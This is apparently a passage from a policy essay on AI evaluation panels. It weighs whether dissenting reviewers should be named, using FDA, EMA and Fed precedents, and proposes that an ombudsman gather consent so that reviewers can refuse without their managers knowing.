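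Publicity can endanger other dissenters. One FDA reviewer described meetings with patient groups about eteplirsen as intimidating, and a reviewer who publicly opposed a popular AI model might face much worse online. Naming the author of a redacted dissent about a pathogen would reveal to criminals who knows the redacted details. The Fed's experience suggests that junior reviewers might also hold back criticism. OpenAI's firings in October, whatever the reason for them, may have made employees reluctant to sign criticism.

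Dissenting reviewers' anonymity is hard to guarantee because the field is small. If a panel has one virologist, a dissent about virology identifies its author. A reviewer who wants to stay anonymous may therefore have to leave out the subject of the dissent, which readers most need to know. A panel could reduce this problem by having at least two specialists in each subject.

The EMA's compulsory naming of dissenters suits its members, because governments appoint them to take positions on behalf of the public. It would also suit the senior members of an AI panel. Evaluation organizations should expect to be named, as audit firms are, since their reputation is part of what the developer is paying for. The FDA's rule of naming only those who consent seems fairer for junior staff. The panel could publish an unnamed reviewer's declared interests, and the regulator could be told the name so that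 it can investigate any accusation of bias.

Consent also has to be voluntary. If the reviewer's manager asks for it, refusing may look like a lack of confidence in the objection, and agreeing may look like disloyalty. An ombudsman could ask instead, once the text is final, and not tell managers who refused.
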